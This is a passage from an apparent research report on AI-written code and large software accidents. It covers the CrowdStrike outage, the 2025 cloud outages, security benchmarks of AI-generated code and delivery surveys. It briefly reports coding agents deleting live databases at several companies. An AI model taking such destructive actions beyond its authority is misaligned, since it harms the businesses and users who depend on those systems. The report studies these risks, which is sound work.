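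They would leave preventing accidents mainly to the companies that build and use AI systems. In many cases they expect market forces to give companies enough reason to be careful, and they expect safety regulation to cover the rest. Self-driving cars are their main example. Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and shut down.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend methods from ordinary safety engineering. A fail-safe puts a system into a safe state when it malfunctions, and a circuit breaker stops it when a measurement passes a set limit. "Least privilege" means giving a program access only to what its task requires, so an agent that cleans up old servers couldn't delete the one running ambulance dispatch. Designers can also make actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because they expect that person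 to start approving without checking, much like the engineer who stopped reading an agent's requests after the first 200.

They also argue that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior or outcomes, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most used decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that testers can't anticipate everything a complex model will do. For example, a tool from the hospital software company Epic seemed good at predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but missed two thirds of cases in real use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis.

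The sepsis tool is a mixed example, since hospitals were already using it when its weakness was discovered. The argument about slow adoption is also stronger for machine-learning controllers than for code. An electricity company can refuse to let AI control its turbines and still install an update that AI wrote, because its software supplier chose to use AI. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the essay, they thought AI's effect on real-world software engineering was modest. The effect is no longer modest at companies where AI writes most of the code.

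Ordinary safety practice often improves because of a disaster. The essay mentions the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden stock market plunge that led to new limits on trading, and lists steamboats, mines and early aviation among the industries that regulation made safer. Many people died in all three before that happened. So Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that society will learn to manage AI accidents, but the first large one could still happen before it does.

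They allow for exceptions. Competition might push companies to take more risks than usual, and a single company might become so large that its failure harms everyone. Their example is one AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes an enormous loss of data. They also leave military AI out of their analysis. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, makes the more basic objection that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI resembles earlier technologies.

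Even so, the normal-technology view raises a problem for the prediction, which could come true simply because AI had become the usual way to write software. Suppose defective code causes ten large losses over a century, whoever writes it. If AI writes 90% of the code and makes mistakes at the same rate as people, about nine of the ten losses will be linked to AI, even though AI caused no extra losses. The link to AI would matter for judging danger only if AI changed how often failures happen, how far they spread or how hard they are to stop.

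### The questions in dispute

The prediction and its rivals disagree, or depend on different answers, on these questions of fact:

- **How far can one fault spread?** If staged rollouts and varied software usually contain a bad update, a very large accident needs much more bad luck.
- **How often is AI-written code defective?** Kleppmann's hopes depend on AI producing code with fewer serious defects than people do, at the volume companies now release.
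- **What do coding agents do in live systems?** Narayanan and Kapoor expect limits on access and reversible actions to contain their mistakes, but companies have to use those limits.
- **Does finding flaws faster make systems safer?** The benefit shrinks if hurried repairs break things.
- **Do AI-written systems share the same defects?** If a few models write most of the world's code, programs from unrelated companies might fail on the same day.
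- **What can machine-learning controllers do without a person or a safety layer stopping them?** An adviser that suggests a pump speed is much less dangerous than a controller that sets it.
- **How much damage have control-software failures done in the past?** The record can show whether accidents tend to pass $1 billion, 50 deaths, or neither.
- **Could an accident become catastrophic?** A loss on that scale may take the kind of deliberate targeting that only an attacker provides.
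- **Could investigators show that AI wrote the faulty code?** If they can't, the first large AI-linked accident might happen without anyone recognizing it.

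## How one faulty update stopped 8.5 million computers

On July 19, 2024, a faulty file from CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. The outage is the best-documented example of a single fault spreading. Nothing published suggests that AI wrote the faulty code or triggered the crash, but a defect written by AI in the same product would have spread the same way.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the content that caused the crash as "separate and distinct" from the AI models that the company's product uses to detect malicious software. The company's engineers write that content themselves.

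### A form with one field too many

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that runs on customers' computers and watches for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has access to all of the computer's memory and hardware. If an ordinary program such as a web browser tries to read memory it isn't allowed to access, Windows can close that program and keep running, but if code in the kernel does the same, Windows stops the whole computer and shows a blue error screen.

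CrowdStrike updates the sensor in two ways. New versions of the sensor go through long testing, including Microsoft's certification tests. Between versions, the company sends small files called Rapid Response Content, which describe suspicious behavior the sensor should look for. CrowdStrike treats these files as configuration data, so it can respond to a new kind of attack without changing the kernel code.

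The files work like filled-in forms. A "template type" is the blank form, with a fixed number of fields. An engineer creates a "template instance" by filling in each field with a pattern to look for. On the customer's computer, a part of the sensor called the Content Interpreter compares those patterns with what programs are doing.

In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a template for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. The template's definition file specified 21 fields, but the sensor's code gave the interpreter only 20 values to compare.

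The tests missed the mismatch because they all used a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the interpreter never looked up the missing value. The first files customers received had the same wildcard. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024), the company released one of these files on March 5 and three more in April, and all four worked as expected. By July the defect had gone unnoticed for about five months.

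On July 19 CrowdStrike released two more template instances, one of which had a real pattern in the 21st field. Before release, a program called the Content Validator compared the file with the form's definition and passed it because the definition allowed 21 fields. CrowdStrike didn't test the new instances in the interpreter, which would have revealed the mismatch.

The interpreter keeps its 20 values in a list called an array. It had no bounds check, which is code that would have prevented it from looking for a 21st item. When Windows next reported named-pipe activity, the interpreter read the memory just past the end of the array, an error called an out-of-bounds read. Each item in the array is the address of a piece of text stored elsewhere, so the interpreter treated the stray data as an address and tried to read from it. In the crash that CrowdStrike analyzed, that address didn't point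 to valid memory, so Windows stopped the computer.

Formal verification could have ruled out this memory error, but only if it started from the right assumption. An engineer who assumed, based on the form's definition, that the interpreter always receives 21 values could have "proved" the faulty code safe.

### Why withdrawing the file was not enough

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). That was just after midnight in New York and early afternoon in Sydney. The company withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Windows computers with version 7.11 or later of the sensor were at risk if they were online in that window and received the update, according to the company's description, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2024).

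Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but the faulty copy remained on the disks of those that had. CrowdStrike's kernel driver loads early when a computer starts, to catch malicious software that also starts early. When an affected computer restarted, the driver read the faulty file and crashed Windows again, often before the computer could download the corrected version.

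Some machines ran long enough to download the corrected file. For the others, CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave a manual workaround. According to GeekWire, someone had to start the computer in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, and delete the faulty file. Many companies encrypt their disks, so their staff first had to find a recovery key for each machine.

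The repair was simple, but many computers needed it. Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Massachusetts, had 45,000 crashed computers and switched to paper records, Healthcare Brew reports. If each computer took 15 minutes to repair by hand, repairing them all would take 11,250 hours, or about seven eight-hour shifts for each of 200 technicians.

By July 29, ten days after the outage, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. CrowdStrike says this number normally varies by about 1% from week to week. The percentage covers all the company's Windows sensors, including those on machines that never crashed, so a good number of machines could still have been broken.

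### Reach and cost

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft says the effect was still large because many CrowdStrike customers run critical services.

Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimates the cost at $5.4 billion, the most widely quoted figure. Parametrix, which sells insurance against outages, modeled the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. It found that the outage disrupted about a quarter of them, including every airline on the list. Health companies lost the most, $1.94 billion according to CIO Dive.

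The estimate leaves out smaller American companies, public bodies and every company based abroad. It also leaves out knock-on losses, such as a supplier's lost sales when a large customer can't place orders. Parametrix published the estimate five days after the outage, when some companies were still recovering. The worldwide total was therefore probably well above $5.4 billion, but nobody has measured it. Even if Parametrix's figure were five times too high, the loss would exceed $1 billion.

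The effect on people's health is much less clear. A 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, cited by Healthcare Brew, checked from outside whether internet-connected services at roughly 2,200 US hospitals were still responding. It found network disruptions at 759 of the hospitals, or about a third. About a fifth of the disrupted services were used directly in patient care.

The researchers could not check inside the hospitals, so they couldn't confirm that CrowdStrike's file caused each disruption. Some of the results could also reflect a failure of Microsoft's Azure cloud service in the central United States, which Parametrix records on July 18. The study did not count deaths or injuries. The CrowdStrike outage caused large financial losses, but there is no published evidence that it came near the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries.

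### Who paid

Delta Air Lines had the best-known losses. It canceled 7,000 flights, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). 2LT reports that Delta puts its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million and its fuel savings at $50 million. The net loss of $500 million is about three and a half times the $143 million average airline loss in Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024).

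The US Transportation Department investigated Delta because other major airlines returned to normal much faster. Reuters' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* (2026) reports that the department closed the case in June 2026 without seeking a penalty. The same faulty file did far more damage to a company that was slow to recover, so recovery speed matters when judging the size of an accident.

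Delta sued CrowdStrike in October 2024. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let most of the case go ahead, including the claim of gross negligence. According to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*, the judge noted Delta's argument that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error. That argument is hard to dispute because, according to CrowdStrike's own analysis, the crash needed only a Windows computer with a recent version of the sensor and ordinary named-pipe activity.

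CrowdStrike argues that its contract with Delta and Georgia law limit any damages it owes. Its lawyer put the amount below $10 million, or 2% of Delta's claim, according to the Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). The two companies were still exchanging evidence when CrowdStrike filed its report for the quarter ending April 30, 2026.

Other claimants have had less success. Courts dismissed a shareholder lawsuit and a lawsuit by airline passengers, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in CrowdStrike's March 2026 annual report. The passengers appealed, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported in June that passenger lawsuits against CrowdStrike and Delta were still pending.

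Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the Fortune 500's losses, and companies are still arguing over some claims. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* describes an insurer that refuses to pay United Airlines because, it says, third parties have already compensated the airline in full.

CrowdStrike recorded about $196 million in expenses, after insurance, from the outage and related matters between July 2024 and April 2026. That is less than 4% of Parametrix's estimate of what the outage cost other companies. The $196 million doesn't include the deals CrowdStrike offered customers afterward or any sales it lost, and Delta could still win a large award. Even so, the gap is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that market forces will often make companies careful enough, because a company has less reason to pay for extra testing if its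 customers bear most of the cost of a failure.

### Three outages in 2025

Three large internet outages in 2025 help show which features of the CrowdStrike case were essential. None of the companies involved has blamed AI-written code.

The Google Cloud outage on June 12 was the most similar. According to Google's incident report, engineers had added code two weeks earlier to a system that checks whether customers' requests are allowed. They released the code region by region, but it did nothing until a particular kind of policy record arrived, so the staged rollout revealed no problem. On June 12 someone added a record with blank fields, and Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, so the checking system crashed over and over.

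Amazon's cloud service, AWS, failed on October 19 and 20 because of a race condition, a defect that appears only when two processes finish in the wrong order. Amazon runs several copies of a program that updates the internet addresses of its DynamoDB database service. One copy was running slowly and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one, just as another copy was deleting old lists. This left DynamoDB with no address in Amazon's northern Virginia region. Many other Amazon services there rely on DynamoDB, so they failed too.

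Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had its outage on November 18. The company uses a machine-learning model to distinguish human visitors from bots. The model needs a file listing the features it uses, such as details of the visitor's request. After engineers changed permissions on a database, the query that builds this file began returning duplicate rows. The file grew past a fixed limit, and the program that read it crashed instead of using an older copy.

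An overlong list in an AI system's file took down much of the web. The outage didn't result from an error in the model's output, and a list that was too long for a program without any machine learning could have had the same effect. Cloudflare's engineers had trouble identifying the cause. Good and bad versions of the file alternated at first, so the network kept recovering and failing again, which led the engineers to suspect an attack.

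| Outage | What failed | How the trigger spread | How engineers repaired it | Length of the main disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 8.5 million Windows computers | to customers' computers in 78 minutes | often one computer at a time | hours to days |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | services in regions worldwide | worldwide within seconds | turned off the new check centrally | under an hour in many regions, nearly three hours in one |
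| AWS, October 2025 | services in one region, and their users elsewhere | no spread needed | restored the address by hand, then cleared backlogs | about 15 hours |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | much of its global network | across the network within minutes | replaced the file with an older copy | about three hours |

### What made the failures wide

CrowdStrike's file did so much damage partly because the sensor ran in the kernel. The same mistake in a program outside the kernel would probably have crashed only that program. Google's and Cloudflare's faulty programs did not run in the kernels of their customers' computers, but customers' requests had to pass through them, so they too could stop everything that depended on them.

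The second feature was that every affected computer ran Windows and had the same defect in its sensor. Parametrix found that software companies, which mostly run their cloud services on Linux rather than Windows, suffered less than most industries. About 700 of the more than 6,000 technology companies it monitors reported an interruption that day, compared with about 300 on a normal workday. Some earlier cloud outages had affected more than 1,000.

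The speed of delivery determined how many computers received the file before CrowdStrike withdrew it. If the company had spread the same 8.5 million deliveries evenly over 24 hours and still withdrawn the file after 78 minutes, about 460,000 computers would have crashed. A slower release might have delayed discovery of the problem, but the first few thousand crashes would have been hard to miss.

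The AWS outage is an exception, because Amazon had not sent out a faulty update shortly before it and the original fault stayed within one region, northern Virginia. Slower updates would not have kept companies elsewhere from losing service, because something they used relied on that region, in some cases without their knowing it.

CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare also shared the weakness of testing or staging their code more carefully than the data it would read. A configuration file or policy record looks less dangerous than a new program, and companies often want to change it quickly. This makes Voster's "misplaced decimal" a more realistic worry than it might sound.

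### What kept them short

CrowdStrike could identify the bad file quickly because the crashes began soon after its release. A defect that silently corrupted records for a month would have been much harder to trace. The file also left customers' data intact, so most computers worked again as soon as someone deleted the file. The NotPetya attack of 2017, by contrast, scrambled computers' disks, and owners had to rebuild the machines.

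Central control also helps with repairs. Google could turn off its faulty check for all its customers, while CrowdStrike's customers had to visit many of their computers in person. Parametrix found that companies relying on physical computers recovered more slowly than companies using the cloud. So moving a service to the cloud may cause more customers to lose it at once but get it back sooner.

Repairing a fault centrally doesn't end an outage if the failure has already put other systems into a bad state. In the AWS outage, engineers restored DynamoDB's address in under three hours, but the system that starts new servers had built up a backlog and took much longer to recover.

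### Whether the changes would stop a repeat

CrowdStrike fixed the mismatch and added the missing bounds check. The software that builds the sensor now rejects any form whose number of fields differs from the number of values supplied. The company found no other forms with this problem. It now tests each field with real patterns as well as wildcards, and tries every new template instance before release.

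CrowdStrike now rolls out new content in stages, with a waiting period at each stage, and customers can choose when and where to install it. Staged rollouts are the change most likely to help against a different defect, because they work even if nobody anticipated it. If 1% of the 8.5 million computers had received the July file first, about 85,000 would have crashed, which would have disrupted some companies but not caused a worldwide outage.

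However, a staged rollout leaves customers at the end of the queue exposed to new attacks for longer. Rapid Response Content exists so that CrowdStrike can react quickly to such attacks, and during a fast-moving one the company will be tempted to shorten or skip the waiting periods.

In November 2024, Microsoft announced Quick Machine Recovery, which lets a computer that keeps failing to start download a fix from the internet through a separate recovery system. This could have spared technicians many visits after the faulty update, if the computers had the feature turned on and could reach a network. Microsoft also began requiring security companies in its partner program to release updates gradually.

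A bigger change would be to move security software out of the kernel. CrowdStrike wrote in August 2024 that Windows still needed significant work before a strong security product could work without a kernel driver. In 2025 Microsoft began giving security companies early access to tools for building products that run outside the kernel. A crash in such a product would leave the computer running, though perhaps unprotected.

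Security software running outside the kernel could still do damage, because it needs the power to delete or block files. In 2010 an update from McAfee, another security company, caused its software to misidentify an essential Windows file as a virus, which disabled many computers running Windows XP. A product outside the kernel could cause the same failure if it had permission to remove system files.

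The 2025 outages also suggest that companies were slow to learn from CrowdStrike's failure. CrowdStrike had published its analysis ten months before Google's blank record spread around the world in seconds, and 15 months before Cloudflare's oversized file did similar damage. After the November outage, Cloudflare said it would treat its own configuration files as cautiously as data from users. On December 5, 2025, before it had finished that work, another configuration change reached its whole network within seconds and caused a second outage of about 25 minutes.

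## How often AI-written code is flawed in tests

Most of the working code that AI agents write on the hardest current security tests contains a known kind of flaw, compared with about 4% of a leading model's working code on one of the easiest tests. Much of that gap probably comes from which tasks the researchers chose, so the figures mean little unless the reader knows how each test was done.

### What a vulnerability looks like

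Suppose a hospital's website lets staff look up patients by surname. The program pastes whatever the user types into a database query, so a search for Smith becomes:

`SELECT * FROM patients WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

An attacker instead types `x' OR '1'='1`, and the query becomes:

`SELECT * FROM patients WHERE surname = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

The quotation mark after the x ends the surname early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every patient's record. Engineers call this SQL injection, after the language of the query. A secure program sends the typed text separately from the command, so the database never treats it as one.

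The same defect can cause an accident. When a nurse searches for O'Brien, the apostrophe ends the surname early and the search fails with an error. A tester who tried only Smith and Jones would notice neither problem.

### How researchers count flaws

Many studies give a model a task with a known trap, such as writing the patient search. Researchers can judge thousands of answers with little effort by using static analysis, in which a program scans the code for suspicious patterns without running it. A scanner would probably catch the pasted query, but scanners also flag harmless code and miss flaws that match no pattern.

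Running an exploit gives more convincing evidence. The tester starts the program, enters the attacker's text and checks whether the program returns the records. This finds only flaws that somebody thought to attack. The tester also has to check that the program works, since a search page that never returns anything would pass the exploit test.

In a controlled trial, researchers give some programmers an AI tool and others none, then compare their code. For example, *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) assigned 159 freelance developers to the paid version of Google's Gemini, the free version or no AI. Trials are slow and expensive, but they can show whether programmers write worse code with AI than without it.

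People often confuse three claims that need different evidence: that AI-written code has flaws, that it has more flaws than human code for the same task, and that the flaw rate is falling with newer models. Testing a single model is enough to show the first. Comparing AI with people requires human results on the same tasks, which most tests don't include.

### The first studies

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) tested GitHub Copilot, an early tool that completed code as a programmer typed, and found that about 40% of its completions in security-relevant situations were vulnerable. A 2023 replication, described in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), found that the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from about 37% to 27%.

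*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in which participants with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Sandoval and colleagues found a smaller effect in another trial, where people writing in the language C with an assistant produced only 10% more security bugs than people without one.

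These results are now mostly of historical interest because the assistants tested suggested short pieces of code to a person, while current agents write whole programs, run them and correct their own mistakes.

### Security tests of current models

*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) tested models on the benchmark CWEval, a fixed set of 119 short problems for comparing models, with solutions of about ten lines. When the prompt didn't mention security, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote a working program 85% of the time and one that was both working and secure 81% of the time, so about 4% of its working programs were insecure. For four smaller models that anyone can download, 29% of working programs were insecure.

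Veracode, which sells security tools and so has a commercial interest in the problem, found much worse results. It gives models 80 tasks that each have a secure and an insecure solution. In 2025, the models chose the insecure solution 45% of the time, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) covers 11 newer models. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed 68% of the security tests, while six passed between 50% and 53%.

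Veracode's tasks cover only four kinds of vulnerability. One is cross-site scripting, in which a website displays one visitor's text in a way that lets hidden commands run in other visitors' browsers. Models passed only 15% of those tests, according to Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026). Their overall average was 56%, so if the four kinds count equally, they averaged about 70% on the other three.

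Other researchers have models write larger programs, then attack those programs. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests models on writing backends, the parts of web services that run on a company's servers. Models must build each of 28 applications with 14 different sets of programming tools. The best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote working code 62% of the time, and the exploits succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports a small test on the same 28 applications that produced 26 working programs, 17 of them secure.

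The hardest tests use features from real projects. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark built from 186 features that human programmers had first written with a vulnerability and later repaired. The researchers removed each feature, asked an agent to write it again, and ran hidden tests of whether the new code worked and whether it was secure. The agent that produced working code most often used Claude 4 Sonnet. Its code worked for 57% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were both working and secure.

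*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) is a broader test, based on 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. Each vulnerability was turned into three tasks, for a total of 450. An agent had to fill in a missing function, write a whole file, and rebuild a larger part of the project. Six leading models wrote working code for 74% to 91% of the tasks. The most secure model, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and was secure for only 25%.

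The agents wrote working, secure code in 34% of attempts on tasks about memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list, but in only 0.7% of attempts on tasks where the danger was revealing private data. Wu and colleagues suggest that good programmers check the length of a list anyway, while knowing which data to withhold requires thinking about who will use the program and how someone might attack it.

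Asking for secure code helps some models much more than others. In Wu and colleagues' test, adding one sentence with this request raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 25% to 46%, with almost no loss of working code, but raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by only one point. Part of the high flaw rate therefore comes from users not asking for security, though GPT-5.6 Sol still failed more than half of the tasks when asked.

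Claude Sonnet 5.5 was not among those six models, so the gap between 4% and most working code isn't due only to task difficulty. But the tasks were also very different, since Wu and colleagues ranked candidate vulnerabilities by how much code the repair changed and how large the project was, and kept the hardest. A company can't infer from either result what share of its own AI-written code is insecure.

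### Whether newer models write safer code

The best evidence of improvement comes from the security company Endor Labs, which runs an adapted version of SusVibes and tells agents to follow good security practice. The table uses Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* for the three older models and Compagna's *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (2026) for the other three. All six models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

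| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works but is insecure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 39.2% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 67.6% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 59.7% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 40.7% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 41.3% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 49.8% | 43% |

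Opus 4.6 wrote far more working code than Sonnet 4, but almost the same share of it was insecure. This made the practical problem worse, because people release only code that works. Out of every 100 tasks, the number that ended in working but insecure code rose from 39 with Sonnet 4 to 68 with Opus 4.6, then fell to 50 with Fable 5.1.

The models may have seen the published repairs during training, so Endor Labs removes solutions that it judges the models recalled. Without that adjustment, Opus 5 would have scored 46.4% for security and beaten Fable 5.1. In June, *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) reported that the company's earlier checks had missed some of this copying. Some older scores may therefore be too high, in which case the real improvement was larger than the table shows.

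Veracode reports that its average pass rate has barely changed from 55%. An average over more than 100 models could hide progress by the best few, as GPT-5.5's 68% suggests. However, Veracode also found that small, medium and large models all scored between 51% and 53%, so weak models alone don't explain the low average. The newest agents may benefit from reading a project and running tests, which short coding tasks give them little chance to do.

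Ordinary correctness has improved much faster. SWE-bench tests whether AI can fix real problems that users reported in open-source projects. According to *The End of Code Review* (2026), GPT-4 solved about 1.7% of them, and by late 2025 the top agents solved more than 70% of a curated subset.

Developers can also train models to write safer code. *SecureVibe* (2026) describes training that made agents plan for security risks and test for them. The agents also improved on kinds of vulnerability that the training had not covered, scoring 11.5 points higher on SusVibes.

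The flaw rate seems to be falling for leading agents, but someone still has to find the remaining flaws. In Fable 5.1's run, 67 of the 156 working solutions were secure. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, points out that a reviewer can't tell which 67 without checking all 156. At half an hour each and $100 an hour, the review would cost $7,800, compared with $672 for the AI.

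### Whether people would do better

Zhao and colleagues included a task in SusVibes only if the original human-written code worked but failed the security tests, so the programmers who first wrote the features would score 0% for security. Fable 5.1 scored 37.4% on Endor Labs' version of the benchmark, but comparing the two scores is unfair to the programmers because the benchmark includes only tasks where their code failed.

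A benchmark made only from features in which people left vulnerabilities can't show whether an AI agent writes safer code than people do. Suppose people write 1,000 features and leave vulnerabilities in 50 of them, and an agent tested on those 50 leaves vulnerabilities in 30. The agent would be safer than people if it left vulnerabilities in 10 of the other 950 features, for a total of 40, but more dangerous if it left them in 40 of the others, for a total of 70.

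Most studies that compare AI-written code with human-written code find the AI code less secure. Besides the early trials, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) found more high-severity vulnerabilities in AI-written code. It also found that the AI code was simpler and had fewer design problems than the human code, but was more repetitive and contained unused parts and leftover debugging commands.

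None of these results covers the models of late 2026. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes that benchmark studies typically examine AI code without comparing it to similar human code. There is reasonable evidence that AI made code less secure between 2021 and 2025, but it is unclear whether current agents do so in ordinary work.

### Keeping code working over time

A program that passes its first tests may still be hard to change later. Maintenance accounts for 60% to 80% of software's lifetime cost, according to *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Sun Yat-sen University and the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

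Each of its 100 tasks starts with an old version of a real Python project. One AI agent checks which of a later version's tests the old code fails and writes a short list of requirements. Another agent changes the code to meet them. They repeat this for up to 20 rounds, trying to match what the project's human developers had achieved in the later version, an average of 233 days after the old one.

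Most models broke working code in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half of the tasks. Marcus cited the benchmark to support his warning that AI-written code would be hard to maintain. He quoted a summary in which 18 agents had worked on 100 codebases and "failed spectacularly". The current version of the paper covers 20 models, and its 100 tasks come from 68 projects.

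"Spectacularly" is too strong a word, because even a model with a 7% chance of breaking something in each round has only about a 23% chance of finishing 20 rounds without a mistake. Chen and colleagues don't report how often human developers break tests over a similar period. A company that runs its tests before every release would also catch these particular mistakes, since the benchmark counts only mistakes that a test detects. The benchmark also shows fast progress, with newer models always scoring higher than older ones from the same company.

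Chen and colleagues also compared the style of the models' successful solutions with that of the human developers' code. Fifteen of the 20 models did better than the developers on surface rules such as line length and naming, but all 20 did worse on a maintainability index, which takes into account how complicated the code's logic is.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences matter in practice. They had an agent make the same change to two versions of a program, one with a part written by people and one with that part written by an agent. Both versions had passed the same tests. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the agent succeeded less often when it built on agent-written code. The largest drop was 13 percentage points.

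In 454 cases, only one version led to success, and in 64% of those it was the human code. The usual measures of complexity mostly failed to explain the gap. The clearest signs were small differences in how the earlier code checked its input and handled errors. The models were older, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the gap may have changed since.

### What a vulnerability count says about accidents

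Some vulnerabilities are very unlikely to cause an accident. In one SusVibes task, an agent wrote a password check that returned faster when an account existed but had no usable password. An attacker could time the replies to learn which usernames exist, but the program would keep working for ordinary users. Cross-site scripting, which models seldom prevented in Veracode's tests, doesn't normally stop a service either.

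Wu and colleagues' results on memory errors, however, are somewhat relevant to outages. The missing bounds check behind the CrowdStrike outage is a standard security flaw. Google's failure to handle blank fields in 2025 was similar, since checking for missing values is one of the usual defenses against the same family of flaws. AI did best on this family but still failed about two thirds of the time.

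A security test would probably miss Amazon's race condition, Cloudflare's oversized file and the leap-year fault in the card-payments example. An ordinary test would miss them too unless someone had thought to test the exact condition that triggers each one. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, "working" means passing an average of 11 tests, so working code can easily contain a latent defect.

A model's vulnerability rate might still indirectly indicate how carefully it writes code. The training in *SecureVibe* supports this, because it also raised the share of working code on SusVibes by 13.6 points. Endor Labs' results are evidence against it, because working code became much more common between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.6 while the share of it that was secure barely changed. Vulnerability counts are therefore weak evidence about accidental outages. Patel and colleagues' finding about input checks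 and error handling seems more relevant, because both Google's and Cloudflare's programs crashed on input they should have handled.

### A test that would settle the dispute

*Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) calls for experiments that compare human and AI code on identical tasks. To be decisive, such an experiment would need a random sample of ordinary programming jobs, including many that nobody got wrong. Experienced programmers, current AI agents, and programmers working with agents would each do every job with their usual tools and reviews.

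Testers who didn't know who had written each program would then try to break it. They would run exploits and test conditions that cause accidental failures, such as leap days, blank fields, oversized files, heavy loads and steps that finish in the wrong order. They would ask agents and people to change the surviving programs several times, and repeat the tests. They would also record how much damage each defect could do, since one failed payment system matters more than ten misspelled labels.

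Serious defects may be too rare for an experiment like this to detect. Suppose people introduce an outage-causing defect in one change in 1,000, and AI does so in one in 2,000. Researchers would need about 47,000 changes from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few laboratories could examine that many, but large software companies have records of at least as many changes to live systems.

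## What happens when AI-written code and coding agents reach live systems

Teams that use AI more report more failed releases, and coding agents have deleted live databases at several companies. But the known losses are far below $1 billion, and nobody has yet shown that AI-written changes fail more often than similar changes written by people.

### What delivery teams report

DORA, a research group within Google Cloud, has studied how companies release software for more than a decade. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals. Its measures of instability include the change fail rate, the share of releases that need immediate repair, and the rework rate, the share of releases made only because something broke in live use.

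In 2024, people who used AI more reported slower delivery and more instability. In 2025, heavier users reported faster delivery but again reported more instability. DORA, quoted in RedMonk (2025), describes this as a comparison between two people who have the same traits, environment and processes but use AI to different degrees.

That comparison adjusts only for factors the survey covered. A team whose software keeps breaking may turn to AI for help, which would produce the same correlation even if AI did no harm. The respondents also rated their own teams' performance. According to TechTarget (2025), 90% of them already used AI, so DORA had few non-users for comparison.

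DORA's explanation, in a Google Cloud summary (2025), is that making more changes causes instability where testing and other controls are weak. If so, each AI-written change might be as good as a human one, and the extra failures would come from teams releasing more changes than they can check.

*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game*, a 2026 blog post, discusses a later DORA report whose model has the change failure rate rising from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI. The number of changes grows too. At Spotify, AI-assisted development more than doubled the number of changes per month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), and the company reviewed its testing and its ability to undo changes as a result. A company that went from 1,000 changes a month at a 5% failure rate to 2,000 at 6% would go from 50 failed changes a month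 to 120.

### What the records of their tools show

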